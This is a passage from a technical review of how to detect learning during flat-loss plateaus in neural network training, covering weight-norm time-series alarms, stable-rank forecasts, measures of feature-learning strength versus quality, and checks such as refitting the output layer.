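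The new directions were useful for prediction. Kumar restricted the hidden weights to the student's own main directions and refitted the output weights, without using information about the teacher. In the six clearest configurations, the training loss late in the run was 5 to 11 times the loss after refitting. The restriction also changes the features, so the fixed output weights may not account for all of the difference.

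Weight measurements would have been a poor guide to learning here. The update norm is constant by design and would look the same if learning had stopped. In long runs, the teacher's directions accounted for 83% to 90% of the student's total sensitivity but only 29% to 50% of its squared weight norm.

In deep residual networks, freezing every layer after the first produced a similar plateau. The average loss stayed within 5% in almost all runs while alignment rose by 0.38 to 0.53. The first layer could learn better directions, but the frozen layers couldn't adapt to them. Unfreezing those layers partway through let the loss fall.

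These experiments show that a network can learn while its loss is flat, but not how often this happens in practice. They used exact polar updates on the whole training set, without momentum. In the deep networks, Muon's usual approximation and the momentum settings Kumar tried disrupted the pattern of alignment rising while the loss stayed flat. The evidence for transformers is still limited.

### Monitoring the weight norm

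Measuring features requires extra passes through the network, so a signal in an ordinary training log would be convenient. In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation …*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) looked for such a signal in the norm of all the weights, recorded at every step.

Their method treats 20 consecutive values from the log as the coordinates of a point. It then estimates the dimension of the resulting cloud from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours, the points lie along a curve and the dimension is 1. If it quadruples the number, the dimension is 2. A fall in the estimate suggests that the training dynamics have become simpler.

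They set an alarm threshold using a small image classifier and applied it unchanged to ResNet-18. The alarm detected all six runs in which they froze everything except the final layer, with no false alarms. It missed cases in which they pruned weights (set them to zero) or reduced the learning rate.

This is impressive for a single number covering the whole network. But someone who logs updates layer by layer would see a frozen layer immediately, because its update is zero. A simpler statistic from the same log, the average absolute change between successive weight norms, was also more reliable in the small classifier:

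| Result | Dimension estimate | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| Changes detected, fixed time | 27 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Changes detected, varied times | 19 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| False alarms in unchanged runs, varied times | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A fall in the estimate is also ambiguous. Freezing layers and pruning half the weights both lowered it, but freezing concentrated the updates in fewer directions, while pruning spread them over more.

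The signal was weak for grokking. Karlov and Kravatskiy checked whether the estimate was higher while held-out accuracy climbed from 10% to 90% than before or after. It was higher in two of six comparable transformer runs, and in only one when they defined the climb as 20% to 80%. Even a reliable peak at that point would give no advance warning, since the accuracy would already be rising.

They also found a dip near the time of generalization. With 24 of 26 settings of the method, the dip was deeper in every grokking run than in any control run. After they removed the linear trend from each stretch of the log, none of the settings separated the grokking runs from the control runs, so the dip probably reflected slow drift in the weight norm.

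### Forecasting from early representations

In *Representations Have Trajectories*, Gowda and Mittal (2026) tried to use early representations to predict whether a run would succeed. They trained 2,268 small networks to reproduce a linear function from 32 examples. At intervals, they computed the stable rank of each layer's activations and recorded the lowest value across layers. A stable rank near 1 means one direction dominates the layer's response to every input.

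A quarter of the way through training, they sorted the runs by whether the stable rank had ever fallen to about 1.5 or below, and whether it had then recovered. Of the 618 runs that had recovered, 35.8% eventually succeeded, compared with 4.9% of the 930 that were still stuck. The gap remained when they varied the thresholds.

Success here meant reaching a low training loss, so the result doesn't show that stable rank can predict grokking. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the optimizer, activation function, depth or initialization, which affect both rank and success. Half of the runs started with rank-one weights. In a separate retrospective analysis, the training setup alone predicted success with an AUC of 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the full rank history raised the AUC only to 0.966.

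The most severe collapses were already present after the first training step. In these cases the measurement identifies a network that started in a bad state, which is useful but doesn't show much about learning. Gowda and Mittal haven't tested the measurement as a rule for stopping runs early. A fair test would compare it with a forecast from the training loss at the same point.

A high rank isn't necessarily a good sign either. Among 192 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, 18 kept a high stable rank throughout, and all 18 failed because their gradients had vanished. Another network reached 90% accuracy with a minimum stable rank of about 1.05. One direction dominated its narrowest layer, but weaker directions still carried information.

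### Strength and quality of features

The main objection to measures of feature change is that a large change can be useless. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, argue that existing measures capture the strength of feature learning and that its quality is a separate matter. They define quality by comparing a network with its lazy approximation after both have trained on the same data:

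feature-learning gap = test error of the lazy approximation − test error of the network

A positive gap means that the network benefited from changing its features.

To test the measures of strength, they trained networks on true labels and on randomly shuffled ones. Shuffled labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new examples, so a measure of quality should distinguish the two cases. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, neither the change in the network's linear approximation since initialization nor a measure of how few last-layer features the network used distinguished them.

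On an artificial task built from products of input variables, the first measure looked better at first. Once there were about 3,000 training examples, it rose for true labels but not for shuffled ones. This difference disappeared when the researchers multiplied the network's output by 100, although the multiplication barely affected the test error.

Nam and colleagues found the same separation in other settings. ResNet-18 showed strong feature learning on CIFAR-10 whether they shuffled none, 10% or all of the labels. In another experiment, they encoded a label in the first ten pixels of each digit image, using the correct label for training images and a random one for test images. When they trained the full network, it learned to rely on those pixels and did badly on the test images. When they trained only the last layer, the network had to use random features of the whole image, and it generalized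 better.

Representations can change a great deal without any learning. Nam and colleagues trained a network with strong weight decay and a tiny learning rate, which shrank its weights almost to zero. The CKA similarity between its features and the initial ones fell from 1.0 to 0.20, while its accuracy stayed at about 10%, the level of guessing.

The objection is convincing against the claim that feature change implies generalization, but weaker against using feature change to detect learning during a plateau. A network that memorizes shuffled labels has still learned something, even if what it learned is useless for new examples.

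In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) judge a layer's quality for a given task by how easily a linear classifier can separate the clouds of activations of different classes. The fewer dimensions the classifier needs, the higher the layer's "manifold capacity". In a VGG-11 network trained on CIFAR-10, the shape and arrangement of these clouds kept changing after both training and test accuracy had levelled off.

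Chou and colleagues also varied how strongly networks learned features on CIFAR-10, then trained a linear classifier on the last layer's features to recognize CIFAR-100 classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 improved at first as feature learning got stronger, but dropped sharply at the highest strengths, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 held up.

### Checking whether the new features are useful

Held-out accuracy is the most direct check, and without it we can't tell memorization from a general solution. But it may not rise until late in a grokking run. A probe for a known solution can show progress sooner. Lyle and colleagues cite earlier work on modular arithmetic that detected the features of the general solution before test accuracy rose. Such a probe requires knowing what the solution looks like, which is rarely possible for a language model.

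Refitting the output layer, as Kumar did, doesn't require a known solution. To study a plateau in generalization, one would fit a new output layer to the training examples at each checkpoint and test it on held-out ones. If the new layer's test accuracy rises while the network's own stays flat, the hidden layers are improving and the existing output layer isn't yet using the improvement. If neither rises, the features may still be changing in a way that helps only once later hidden layers adapt.

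Interventions can then test whether the change matters. Resetting a layer to its weights from the start of the plateau shows whether the final network depends on what that layer learned during the plateau. A second run on shuffled labels shows how much feature change memorization alone produces. If both runs give similar feature-change scores, those scores are not evidence that the network is learning to generalize.
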